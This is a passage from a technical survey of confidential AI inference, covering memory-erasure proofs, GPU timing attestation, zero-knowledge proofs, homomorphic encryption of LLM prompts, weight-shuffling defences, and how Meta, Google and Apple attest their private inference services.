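Other protocols try to leave no room for the unwanted data. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier makes a device fill its memory with random-looking data and then checks that the data is there. Random data can't be compressed to make room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as a moment when the verifier and the device hold the same data, which is as large as the device's entire writable memory.

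A device can cheat these protocols by sending its secrets, or the work of answering the challenge, to another machine. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software memory-erasure protocol in 2010, and all such protocols up to 2019 assumed that the device was isolated while the protocol ran. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) proved that it is enough to make the weaker assumption that communication with the other machine is relatively slow.

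samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes how the engineering company Amodo Design tested their approach on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. To avoid sending hundreds of gigabytes over the network, the verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine calculates the data itself.

1. Each memory location gets a label, which is a hash of its number and the labels of several earlier locations. To calculate one label, the machine first needs the labels it depends on.
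2. The machine keeps only labels that would take a long time to recalculate if it threw them away.
3. The verifier asks for labels at random locations and rejects any reply that is late.

The time limit must be shorter than the time needed to recalculate a missing label. The company assumed a generous 1 millisecond for a message's round trip. At the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes a second, a cheater could calculate 40,900 hashes in that time, so the design required at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate any missing label.

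This security takes a lot of computing time. Filling 130 GiB as one large structure would mean calculating 9.1 trillion labels to keep 4.4 billion, which would take about 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller structures made it much faster. samdorey estimates that the process would take 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, or more than 24 hours if its disks are included, because the test disk slowed to 160 MB/s on long writes. The verifier also has to wipe every device at the same time, or the operator could move data from one to the next. Up to about 1 GiB would remain unwiped because the machine needs it for the operating system and drivers.

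Such a wipe is useful between customers, but it also removes the model. During inference, the verifier could fill only the remaining memory, which is less than 9 GB on an H100 with 70 GB of weights and 1.3 GB of KV cache. Filling it would show that the GPU has no room for a second copy of the model, but not whether the first copy is encrypted.

A test on a real H100 has the same shortage of space. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) kept a 60 GB block of random data in GPU memory and sent challenges that required reading parts of it in an unpredictable order. When they moved the block to the host's memory, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the test pushed some of the block out of GPU memory and visibly slowed the replies. The test could therefore expose an operator who secretly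 runs a large model, but it couldn't be used alongside an approved model of that size. Monfared and colleagues report no error rates and say their measurements aren't cryptographic proof. The GPU would also pass the test whether or not it encrypted its memory.

The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* considers a GPU that is supposed to be idle. The operator fills its memory with data that is slow to calculate, and the verifier continuously asks questions whose answers depend on all of that data. By the note's rounded figures for an H100, reading 100 GB at about 3,000 GB/s takes 33 milliseconds. If the verifier allows twice that time, the operator could keep up to 0.7 GB of the data on a disk, fetch it at 10 GB/s before the deadline, and use the freed GPU memory for something else. That is far too little memory for a 70 GB model.

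The note also sketches a protocol for a GPU doing real work. The verifier would scramble the memory's contents and supply an obfuscated program that could compute on them without revealing how to unscramble them. Known obfuscation methods would add enormous overhead, and the note warns that it probably contains major errors.

### Timing the GPU's own code

A verifier can check which program is running instead of testing what is in memory. If that program encrypts everything it writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, the customer has indirect evidence that the memory holds ciphertext.

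*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) implements a test of this kind for NVIDIA's A100, which lacks the H100's confidential mode. A trusted program in an SGX enclave on the CPU sends the GPU a random challenge. The GPU calculates a checksum of the testing code itself, in an order that depends on the challenge. The code keeps every processor on the GPU busy, so an attacker who adds instructions to fake the result should finish late. If the checksum is correct and arrives on time, the enclave and the GPU establish a secret key, and the tested code checks and starts the customer's program.

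The measurements were precise enough to detect a single added instruction. The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations higher, at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one no-op to the main loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

However, that version lacked self-modifying code, the design's defence against an attacker who runs altered code while calculating the checksum from a clean copy. With the defence included, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, leaving idle time that an attacker could use. Adding more calculations restored full speed, but the CPU then needed 8 to 39 minutes to work out the correct answer. Ivanov and colleagues consider this impractical and think that NVIDIA, which knows the chip's internal details, could do better.

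*SAGE* also depends on several conditions that a remote customer can't easily check. The verifier must know the exact GPU model and its clock speed, and must run on the same machine as the GPU so that the operator can't send the challenge to a faster GPU elsewhere. The GPU's hardware and driver must be trustworthy. The customer must also trust the SGX enclave that runs the timer, even though WireTap and TEE.fail let someone with physical access forge SGX reports.

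The checksum covers only 512 KB, a tiny part of an A100's memory. An older scheme for small devices, SWATT, checked all of the memory, but this would take far too long on a GPU. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) criticizes SWATT and its successor Pioneer more broadly for giving no formal limit on how much extra work an attacker can hide. *SAGE* builds on both, and its evidence is also experimental. The attacks its designers tried were too slow, but someone may find a faster one.

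Timing can also help identify hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in memory timing to recognise a GPU without relying on a key from the manufacturer. This could make it harder to substitute one card for another, but the timings don't show whether the card encrypts its memory.

### Proofs that the answer is correct

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. After running the model, the operator generates a proof that the committed weights and the user's prompt produce this answer. The user can check the proof much faster than they could run the model.

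These proofs have become much faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per parameter and token. An early one, zkLLM, took 30.2 picoseconds, or about 0.4 seconds per token for its 13-billion-parameter model. Sable's own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds, or roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, but part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and the system doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that the two published systems that report a comparison are 24 to about 1,000 times slower than running the model without a proof.

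Checking only a sample takes even less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculations in randomly chosen layers, and its method has been run once on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) starts from a random output value, follows a random path back through the network, and checks the calculation at each step.

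A zero-knowledge proof of inference does not show where the data was stored. It proves a mathematical relationship between the weights, the prompt and the answer, which is the same whether or not the GPU's memory is encrypted. An operator could run the model on an unprotected machine and produce the proof on another machine the next day. "Zero-knowledge" refers to what the user learns, and the operator ordinarily needs the plaintext weights to construct the proof.

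Such proofs give users strong evidence that nobody has altered the weights and that the operator has not substituted a cheaper model, but no evidence that their prompts stay private.

### Why messages can't prove that no copy exists

None of these protocols can prove the fourth of the five claims, that no readable copy exists elsewhere. Suppose an honest operator passes a test. A dishonest operator sets up an identical machine, but first copies the readable weights to a disk and disconnects it. The disk plays no part in the test, so the second machine sends the same messages at the same times. Whatever rule the verifier uses, it has to accept both operators or reject both.

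The underlying reason, given in *Proving Erasure* (2019), is that copying ordinary information leaves no detectable trace. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) likewise says that certifying deletion in an ordinary cloud is impossible without further assumptions.

Quantum information is an exception, since physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. A server that stored data in such states could prove that it had deleted the data. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025) also describes a way to test repeatedly that nobody has stolen the data, without destroying it. These methods require quantum hardware, so they don't apply to GPU memory, which stores ordinary bits.

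For ordinary data, the verifier has to add an assumption about the physical world, and each one can fail in its own way.

| Assumption | What it makes possible | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has only the declared memory | Filling that memory leaves no room for a copy | An undeclared disk |
| Links to other machines are slow | Time limits expose data fetched from elsewhere | A copy that the operator never needs to fetch |
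| The operator wants to save money | A second copy costs more than it saves | A copy that is worth stealing |
| Inspectors watch everything that leaves the building | A copy can't leave unnoticed | Hidden signals, or a disk in someone's pocket |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every cable between a group of AI machines and the outside world. The taps would record a hash of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and examine it in a secure facility. A separate gateway would remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in their headers. The proposal is aimed at international agreements on AI, where neither side trusts the other's processors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research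 Institute (MIRI), adds physical monitoring, memory wiping and air-gapping (disconnecting the machines from outside networks).

Limiting the speed of the outgoing connection would also help, because text takes up little space. A thousand users who each receive 48 tokens per second need only about 200 KB/s, at roughly four bytes per token. Stealing the 70 GB of weights would take an operator about four days using that whole connection, compared with 1.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. However, prompts are much smaller than weights, and the operator could still send out thousands of them in a second.

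These measures can only cover copies made after they begin, so they can't rule out copies that a developer made while training the model.

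## Computing directly on encrypted data

Every method so far tries to establish what happens inside a machine that someone else controls. Homomorphic encryption lets a user protect a prompt without knowing what happens there. The user encrypts the prompt with their own key, the operator's GPU computes on the ciphertext, and the user decrypts the result. The GPU never has the key, so its memory can't hold the prompt in readable form, regardless of the chip or the operator's settings.

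### A small example

Most work on language models uses a homomorphic scheme called CKKS. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, give its encryption formula, which also works in miniature with whole numbers. Let the secret key be *s* = 7, and keep only the last four digits of every result (arithmetic modulo 10,000). To encrypt a number *m*, the user picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and calculates

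*b* = 100*m* + *e* − *a* × *s*

The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). To decrypt it, the user calculates *a* × *s* + *b* and divides by 100.

| Ciphertext | *a* | *b* | *a* × 7 + *b* | Decrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, with an error of 2 | 1,234 | 1,664 | 302 | 3.02 |
| 5, with an error of −1 | 4,321 | 252 | 499 | 4.99 |
| 4 times the first plus 2 times the second | 3,578 | 7,160 | 2,206 | 22.06 |

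The last row shows a weighted sum, 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 22, which is a calculation models do all the time. The operator multiplied both parts of each ciphertext by a weight and added the results, without using the key. This increased the error to 6.

A key of 7 is easy to guess. In practice, *a*, *b* and the key are polynomials, typically with 65,536 coefficients. Security depends on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard to solve.

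Real weights are fractions, so the operator has to scale them up as well. Each product then carries the scaling factor twice, and a step called rescaling divides one of them out. Rescaling also shrinks the modulus, which is 10,000 in the example and far larger in practice. After a few dozen multiplications in a row, the modulus is too small for further multiplication, and the operator has to enlarge it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping also removes accumulated error in some other schemes, but in CKKS it adds a little, so designers have to keep errors small throughout.

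### How a transformer layer runs

A CKKS ciphertext typically holds 32,768 numbers in separate slots. The GPU can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot and rotate the slots, but it can't efficiently pick out a single number, so designers have to build matrix multiplication from these operations. For example, to multiply a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by an encrypted vector (3, 5), the operator multiplies the matrix's diagonals by rotated copies of the vector and adds the results.

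(1, 4) × (3, 5) + (2, 3) × (5, 3) = (3, 20) + (10, 9) = (13, 29)

Packing, the arrangement of numbers in the slots, greatly affects speed. When a model generates one token at a time, its vectors have only a few thousand numbers and would leave most slots empty. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the spare slots with interleaved copies of the vector. In the paper's example with four numbers and eight slots, this cuts the rotations from six to three and the successive multiplications from two to one.

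Softmax, which turns attention scores into shares that add up to one, needs exponentials and division, and CKKS has neither. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, describe some substitutes. One is

*eˣ* ≈ (1 + *x* ÷ 128)¹²⁸

which takes only seven squarings. For *x* = −1 it gives 0.3664, and the true value is 0.3679. To find 1 ÷ *a*, the operator can start from a rough guess *y* and repeatedly replace it with *y*(2 − *ay*).

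Other functions are approximated by polynomials that are accurate only over a fixed range. A wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial, which takes more multiplications. Language models need a wide range because they produce a few activations far larger than the rest. Park and colleagues reduce these outliers by adding fixed tokens before the prompt and by rotating the model's coordinates, which spreads a large value over many positions. A new prompt could still push a value out of range, and the operator wouldn't notice because the value is encrypted.

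Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system for running Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts. They timed each part of one layer on an H100 with a 128-token prompt.

| Part of the layer | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 4.32 |
| Bootstrapping | 2.30 |
| Attention, including softmax | 1.40 |
| Rearranging packed data | 1.27 |
| Query, key and value projections | 1.09 |
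| Normalization | 0.49 |
| Attention output projection | 0.24 |
| Other | 0.01 |

Using less accurate polynomials where the model tolerated them saved some time. For SiLU, a function in the feed-forward network, this cut the time per layer from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds.

### What the user no longer has to verify

Every step in the layer that uses prompt data takes in and produces ciphertext. The activations and the KV cache therefore stay encrypted under the user's key in GPU memory, and also in the caches and registers, where ordinary memory encryption leaves plaintext. An interposer or a hostile administrator would get only ciphertext, and forging an attestation report would gain the operator nothing, because the user never relied on one. The user can also be confident that the operator has no readable copy of the prompt elsewhere, which no hardware evidence could establish.

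The user still has to trust the software on their own device. In Fan and colleagues' system, this software splits the prompt into tokens, converts them to vectors, encrypts the vectors and later decrypts the result. If the operator supplies the software, the user needs to know that it doesn't send the key or the prompt anywhere. Users can check a program on their own computer much more easily than a GPU in a data centre.

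The user should also ask exactly what is encrypted. Fan and colleagues treat the prompt's length and the running time as public. Park and colleagues accept prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypt only the last 128, assuming the rest isn't sensitive. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues found in *SoK* (2026) that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. Some systems save time by packing several users' prompts into one ciphertext. Lim and colleagues note that this may require those users to share a key. Anyone with that key could decrypt all of their prompts.

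### Speed, memory and accuracy

Encrypted inference has become much faster. *Cerium* (2025), a system that spreads the work over several GPUs, took 295 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B on eight H100s, according to Park and colleagues. Less than a year later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 25.3 seconds for the same model, prompt length and number of H100s.

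Generating the answer is slower because the model has to run again for every token. *ROSETTA* (2026) combines CKKS with a second homomorphic scheme to handle the non-linear steps. Systems of this kind usually have the user's device choose each token, so the device has to stay online. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes the first system to run the whole loop, including the choice of token, on a GPU server under CKKS.

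| System | Model and task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, each new token | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, each new token | GPU | Under 100 s |
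| *ROSETTA* | Models up to 8 billion parameters, each new token | GPU | 1.3 to 6.8 min |
| *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | GPT-2 small, each new token | H100s | 544 s |

Park and colleagues estimated their figure by multiplying the time for one layer by 32. The last system took 4,630 seconds for the prompt alone, on a model far smaller than the others. Its designers project 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token for Llama 3 8B with 32 tokens of context. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed private inference and document retrieval together and found no design that kept everything confidential from query to answer.

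Ordinary inference is thousands of times faster than inference on encrypted data. An RTX PRO 6000 can read the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model in about 10 milliseconds, which is roughly how long an unencrypted prompt of this length should take. The encrypted version takes about 8,500 times as long. Al Badawi and colleagues put the gap at about four orders of magnitude. By contrast, a well-configured GPU in confidential mode loses only a few percent of its speed. At 33 seconds per token on eight GPUs, a twenty-token sentence takes 11 minutes.

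Encryption also takes up a lot of memory. With Fan and colleagues' settings, a full-size ciphertext occupies about 39 MB and holds 32,768 numbers, which would take up 66 KB unencrypted. Their system fits on one H100, with peak memory use of 58.9 GiB, because the ciphertexts shrink as the modulus does and the weights stay unencrypted.

Some differences in speed may reflect weaker encryption. For polynomials of a given length, a larger modulus makes the encryption easier to break. Fan and colleagues' moduli total roughly 2,200 bits, while those of You and colleagues total at most 1,747 bits in a benchmark with polynomials of the same length. A user comparing two services should therefore ask about the security level as well as the speed.

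Answers computed on encrypted data seem to lose little accuracy, although the evidence for larger models is limited. For Llama 3 8B, You and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.035% in the final activations. Fan and colleagues tested their polynomials without encryption and found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They did not report perplexity for encrypted runs, but in a separate test on one prompt, all three encrypted runs produced the expected next token. Errors are more likely to affect longer answers, and the GPT-2 system sometimes chose a different token from the unencrypted model.

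Dedicated chips might narrow the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that Intel's Heracles is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server CPU at the mathematical operations used to compute on encrypted data. That comparison doesn't show how Heracles would compare with a GPU at running a language model, and Techstrong.it reports that Intel has announced no plans to sell it. *AscendFHE* (2026) uses Huawei's existing AI chips instead. It ran encrypted models, including Llama 3 8B, 1.59 to 2.00 times faster than a GPU library adapted to the same chips.

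The largest models in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey have 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. If such a model's weights are public, it is simpler for now to protect prompts by running the model locally and sending nothing to anyone. Homomorphic encryption is more useful when the weights are secret or the model is too large for the user's device, but nobody appears to have used it to run a complete model of the size that leading companies serve.

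### Encrypting the weights as well

In most of these systems, the operator holds the weights in plaintext. This works for a company that serves its own model and wants to reassure users about their prompts, but it doesn't help a developer who rents GPUs and fears that the operator will copy the model.

The developer could encrypt the weights too, but the GPU would have to multiply two encrypted values instead of an encrypted value and an unencrypted one, which Park and colleagues describe as much more computationally demanding. Measurements by Fan and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference, because attention already multiplies encrypted values by each other. For a 128-token prompt, one layer of Llama 3 8B takes about 134 million multiplications between encrypted values in attention, and 27.9 billion between encrypted values and unencrypted weights.

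| Type of multiplication | Number | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted values by weights | 27.9 billion | 5.32 s | 5.2 billion per second |
| Encrypted values by each other | 134 million | 0.80 s | 168 million per second |

At the slower rate, multiplying by the weights in all 32 layers would take about an hour and a half instead of under three minutes. Better algorithms for large matrices could reduce this time, since attention uses small ones.

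Storage is another difficulty. At 32,768 weights per ciphertext, the model would need about 244,000 ciphertexts. Even if each were only large enough to allow one multiplication, at 2 MB, they would total about 500 GB, compared with 16 GB for the unencrypted weights.

The parties also have to agree on who holds the key. A developer who uses the model privately can encrypt the weights and prompts under one key. But if a separate user holds that key to read the answers, the user could also decrypt the weights if the operator shared the encrypted copy. Some schemes avoid this by requiring both the developer and the user to take part in decryption, but the developer then has to help decrypt every answer.

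### Whether the operator computed correctly

Homomorphic encryption hides the prompt but doesn't prove that the operator ran the right model. In the small example, the operator could add 100 to *b* in the final ciphertext, and the user would decrypt 23.06 instead of 22.06 with no sign of tampering. An operator could also save money by running a smaller model. Fan et al. and Yu et al. both assume that the operator follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees.

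Tampering can also threaten privacy. An operator could alter a result so that it decrypts to nonsense only if the hidden value is above some threshold. If the user then complains or resends the request, the operator learns something about the value. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) describes an attack of this general kind. The GPU's memory holds only ciphertext throughout, so the leak comes from the user's behaviour. Client software can reduce the risk by responding in the same way to good and bad results.

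Verifiable homomorphic encryption lets the client check the result. The client should always accept a correct result and almost always reject a wrong one. One approach that requires little computation is to hide test values among the inputs and check that their outputs are correct, but an operator who can find or copy the hidden values can defeat it. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) attacks lightweight schemes using only the public evaluation keys that every operator needs.

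Zero-knowledge proofs could give stronger evidence, but they would have to cover all the polynomial arithmetic and bootstrapping, which is already thousands of times more work than ordinary inference. Another option is to use trusted hardware only to check correctness. *Retained Encrypted Search with Certified Split Joins* (2026) describes Argos, which verifies homomorphic computation on ordinary hardware and checks the results before anyone decrypts them. Someone who defeated that check could get wrong answers accepted and attempt reaction attacks, but still wouldn't have the user's key.

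A second operator could also repeat the calculation. Homomorphic evaluation uses no secret key and consists of exact integer arithmetic, so two honest operators with the same weights and software should produce identical ciphertexts. This doubles the computation, and it fails if the operators collude.

### Secret sharing and masking

Secret sharing splits each number between two or more servers so that no single server can read it. To share the number 5, a user could send 8,312 to one server and 1,693 to another. Each looks random on its own, but they add up to 10,005, whose last four digits are 0005. If both servers multiply their shares by a weight of 4, the new shares add up to 40,020, whose last four digits are 0020. Multiplying two shared values is harder, because the result includes products of one server's share with the other's, which neither can calculate alone. The servers have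 to exchange messages for each such multiplication.

The weights can also be split into shares, so neither server's GPU memory needs to hold a readable model or prompt. But the two servers' operators could read everything by pooling their shares, and no measurement of the machines can show that the operators will never do this. A user would have to rely on the operators being separate companies with different interests, perhaps in different countries.

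The user's device can act as one of the parties instead, which removes the need for a second company. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the client and server compute every layer together. The client has to keep computing throughout, and the two sides exchange large amounts of data. PUMA, an early system, took about five minutes to run LLaMA-7B in 2023.

Masking is a related method for a server with a trusted CPU and an untrusted GPU. The CPU adds random numbers *r* to the activations *x* and sends the sum to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights *W*. The CPU then subtracts *Wr*, which it calculated in advance.

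*W*(*x* + *r*) − *Wr* = *Wx*

*Retained Encrypted Search with Certified Split Joins* also describes Slalom, which combines this method with random checks of the GPU's results. The GPU's memory holds activations only in masked form, but it holds the weights in plaintext. The CPU has to do the non-linear steps, and the scheme depends on the CPU's trusted execution environment, so TEE.fail and similar attacks could expose the prompt.

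### CloakLM and rearranged memory

*CloakLM* makes the weights harder to reassemble for someone who copies GPU memory or records PCIe traffic, but it doesn't encrypt anything. Its designers describe the goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across memory in 2 MB pages, and fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down theft. Software on the host tracks where everything is, so the model runs normally.

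This adds very little overhead. Shuffling the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic adds about 9 seconds to loading an 8-billion-parameter model. The designers measured no slowdown in individual inference steps. Copying 48 GB out of the GPU took over 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds.

The researchers also tested CloakLM against two earlier attacks. In the first, they copied the GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they failed to rebuild even 64 MB in that time. This is unsurprising because 64 MB fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

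The second test used the method from *Hermes Attack* on a simple yes-or-no classifier. Shuffling the layers cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The designers simulated the PCIe traffic instead of recording it with a probe.

Instead of trying arrangements blindly, a better attacker who had the public base model could match each stolen page to the most similar page in that model. This could work because each page still contains about a million readable weights, and many commercial models are fine-tuned from public ones. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 8,000 pages, so the matching would take at most 64 million comparisons, which a GPU could do quickly by sampling a few hundred weights from each page. Neither of the published tests included this attack.

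CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, because anyone who can read the page mappings can undo the shuffling. It may therefore slow down a neighbouring customer or a thief with a probe, but it offers little protection from an operator who controls the host. It shuffles only the weights, so users' prompts and the KV cache remain as readable as before.

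## What private inference services let their users check

Meta, Google and Apple each run AI models in data centres for phone users, and each promises that it can't read what those users send. Their technical documents describe CVMs, attestation, public logs and outside audits in some detail, but give much less evidence about the memory of the chip that runs the model.

### The chips behind three services

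Meta's Private Processing summarizes WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes a newer use, private conversations with an AI. The models run on H100s attached to AMD-based CVMs, according to Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026).

The paper states that the H100's HBM "is not encrypted" and that this could allow interposer and cold-boot attacks. Meta relies instead on the chip's packaging, the speed of the memory interface, and the GPU's locking of memory during events such as resets. Meta also deletes the KV cache at the end of each request, which shortens the time a user's data stays in the HBM.

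When a model needs several H100s, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted too. Meta says the link's speed and the lack of commercial recording equipment partly make up for this. The lack of commercial equipment is weak protection, because TEE.fail shows that an interposer to record server memory traffic can be built from second-hand parts.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) says the "hardened TPU platform" is comparable to a typical TEE in its privacy and security properties. It lists memory encryption among the system's defences against physical theft of data, but does not say whether this includes the TPUs' memory. The servers that handle requests on the way to the TPUs run in AMD-based CVMs, whose memory is encrypted.

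Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips. In June 2026 it announced that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud, using Intel CPUs with TDX, Google's Titan security chips and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* does not say whether the GPUs' memory is encrypted. NVIDIA says they are Blackwell GPUs, but that generation includes both the RTX PRO 6000, which encrypts its memory, and the B200, for which NVIDIA has not claimed memory encryption.

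| | Meta's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute | Apple's service on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that runs the model | NVIDIA H100 | Google TPU | NVIDIA Blackwell GPU |
| Is that chip's memory encrypted? | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who designed the chip | NVIDIA | Google | NVIDIA |
| Who approves the software | Meta | Google | Apple |
| Who runs the data centre | Meta | Google | Google |

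Google fills all three roles in its own service, so a user who distrusts Google has no other company to vouch for the TPU. In the other two services, NVIDIA vouches for the GPUs.

### What the phone checks before sending a prompt

Meta gives the phone the most to check. When someone asks WhatsApp for a summary, the app and the servers go through five steps.

1. The app connects through a relay run by Fastly, a separate company, which hides the phone's internet address. Meta's systems then choose a CVM without knowing who the user is.
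2. The CVM sends an AMD attestation report. The app, which has AMD's root key built in, checks the signature, the firmware version and a random number that the phone has just supplied.
3. The app checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has signed the hash of the CVM's software. The signature means that Cloudflare has recorded the hash in a log.
4. The first CVM makes similar checks on the CVM that controls the GPU.
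5. The second CVM has already compared the GPU's own report with NVIDIA's reference values during start-up. It would have shut down if they didn't match.

The phone never receives the GPU's report. It relies on the logged software to check the GPU, so a mistake in that software can leave the GPU unverified without any sign on the phone.

Meta's system had this flaw in early 2025, before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that the CVMs turned on confidential mode but never verified a report from the GPU. A Meta engineer could have connected a device that posed as an H100, recorded everything it received, and passed the work to a real GPU with confidential mode off. Meta fixed this by making the CVM check the GPU before starting the service.

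The connection itself may still be open to relay attacks. Meta's 2026 paper describes sending the CPU's report during the TLS handshake, the design in which Sardar and colleagues found this weakness.

Google's phones rely much more on Google. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the client software knows a public key for Google's first server. The matching private key stays in an internal key service, which uses it for the server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report, so the phone's evidence is that Google's own systems accepted that report.

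Anderson and colleagues conclude that outsiders and rogue employees would find it very hard to get users' data, but that Google "as a whole organization" could do so. For example, Borg Prime could approve a modified server that copies every prompt. They call this power unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs and could always build in a way to leak data. Google could do that, but issuing a false token is much easier than secretly altering a chip. Having the phone check the CPU maker's signature itself would at least remove the easier option.

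Apple's plan for Google Cloud includes two protections against stolen attestation keys. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet. It also requires any component that could leak user data to have attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Together, these protections should stop an attacker who uses an Intel key extracted from a server bought elsewhere, but they wouldn't detect an interposer on a server in the ledger.

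In all three services, the user checks the company with software that the same company supplies. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) notes that WhatsApp's source code is not public. Anyone can examine the installed app, but working out what it does would take considerable effort.

### What outsiders can inspect

The phone can't independently check whether a software hash belongs to malicious software. Meta's app accepts any current, unrevoked hash that Cloudflare has logged for the right component. The log creates a record that researchers can investigate later, but it doesn't stop Meta from running a malicious version.

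Meta says it will give eligible researchers the software images that the log entries refer to. If an image contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced, release can take around 90 days or sometimes longer. Hess and colleagues report that CVM images expire after three weeks, so an image could be out of service for more than two months before any outsider sees it.

Researchers also can't rebuild the images from source code and compare the results. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists this as a remaining difficulty. Researchers have to work out what the program does from its machine code instead, which is slower and less certain.

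Hess and colleagues found that the log's entries aren't cryptographically linked, so Cloudflare could show different histories to different people. Each history would look consistent, and researchers would discover the difference only by comparing entries one by one. Meta replied that this would require Cloudflare and Meta to collude. Meta's latest paper still describes the log as a simple one maintained by a third party.

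WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record what their phone sent and which CVMs handled it. The reports contain the AMD attestation report, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signature. Meta's list of the main fields doesn't include a report from NVIDIA, so a user would have no signed record of which GPU processed their messages.

Google publishes hashes of its server software before the software handles any requests, and Pixel phones keep a log of when they use the service. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that two copies of a program are identical, but not to learn what the program does. In November 2025, Google still listed outside inspection of the attestation evidence as a plan for future releases.

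Apple promises the widest access. It says it will publish all the software for its Google Cloud servers and let researchers use live servers in a research mode. It planned to phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer of 2026. Researchers might then be able to measure memory delays with confidential mode on and off, one of the few software tests that could give evidence of GPU memory encryption. Apple has not said whether research mode will allow this.

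### How the public wording compares with the hardware

Several statements about these services use the word "encrypted" in ways that a reader could easily apply to GPU memory.

| Statement | What the technical documents support |
|---|---|
| Meta: "all memory used by the CVM is encrypted" | This is true of the AMD processor's DRAM. The same paper says that the H100's HBM is unencrypted. |
| Hess and colleagues: AMD's and NVIDIA's platforms create new "memory encryption keys" at each launch | The H100 creates new keys for transfers to and from the CVM. It has none for its HBM. |
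| Trail of Bits: the system "processes encrypted user messages" inside TEEs | The messages arrive encrypted, but the CVM decrypts them and the model works on plaintext. |
| Google: "memory encryption" protects against physical theft of data | The memory of the AMD-based CVMs is encrypted. Google does not mention the TPUs' memory. |
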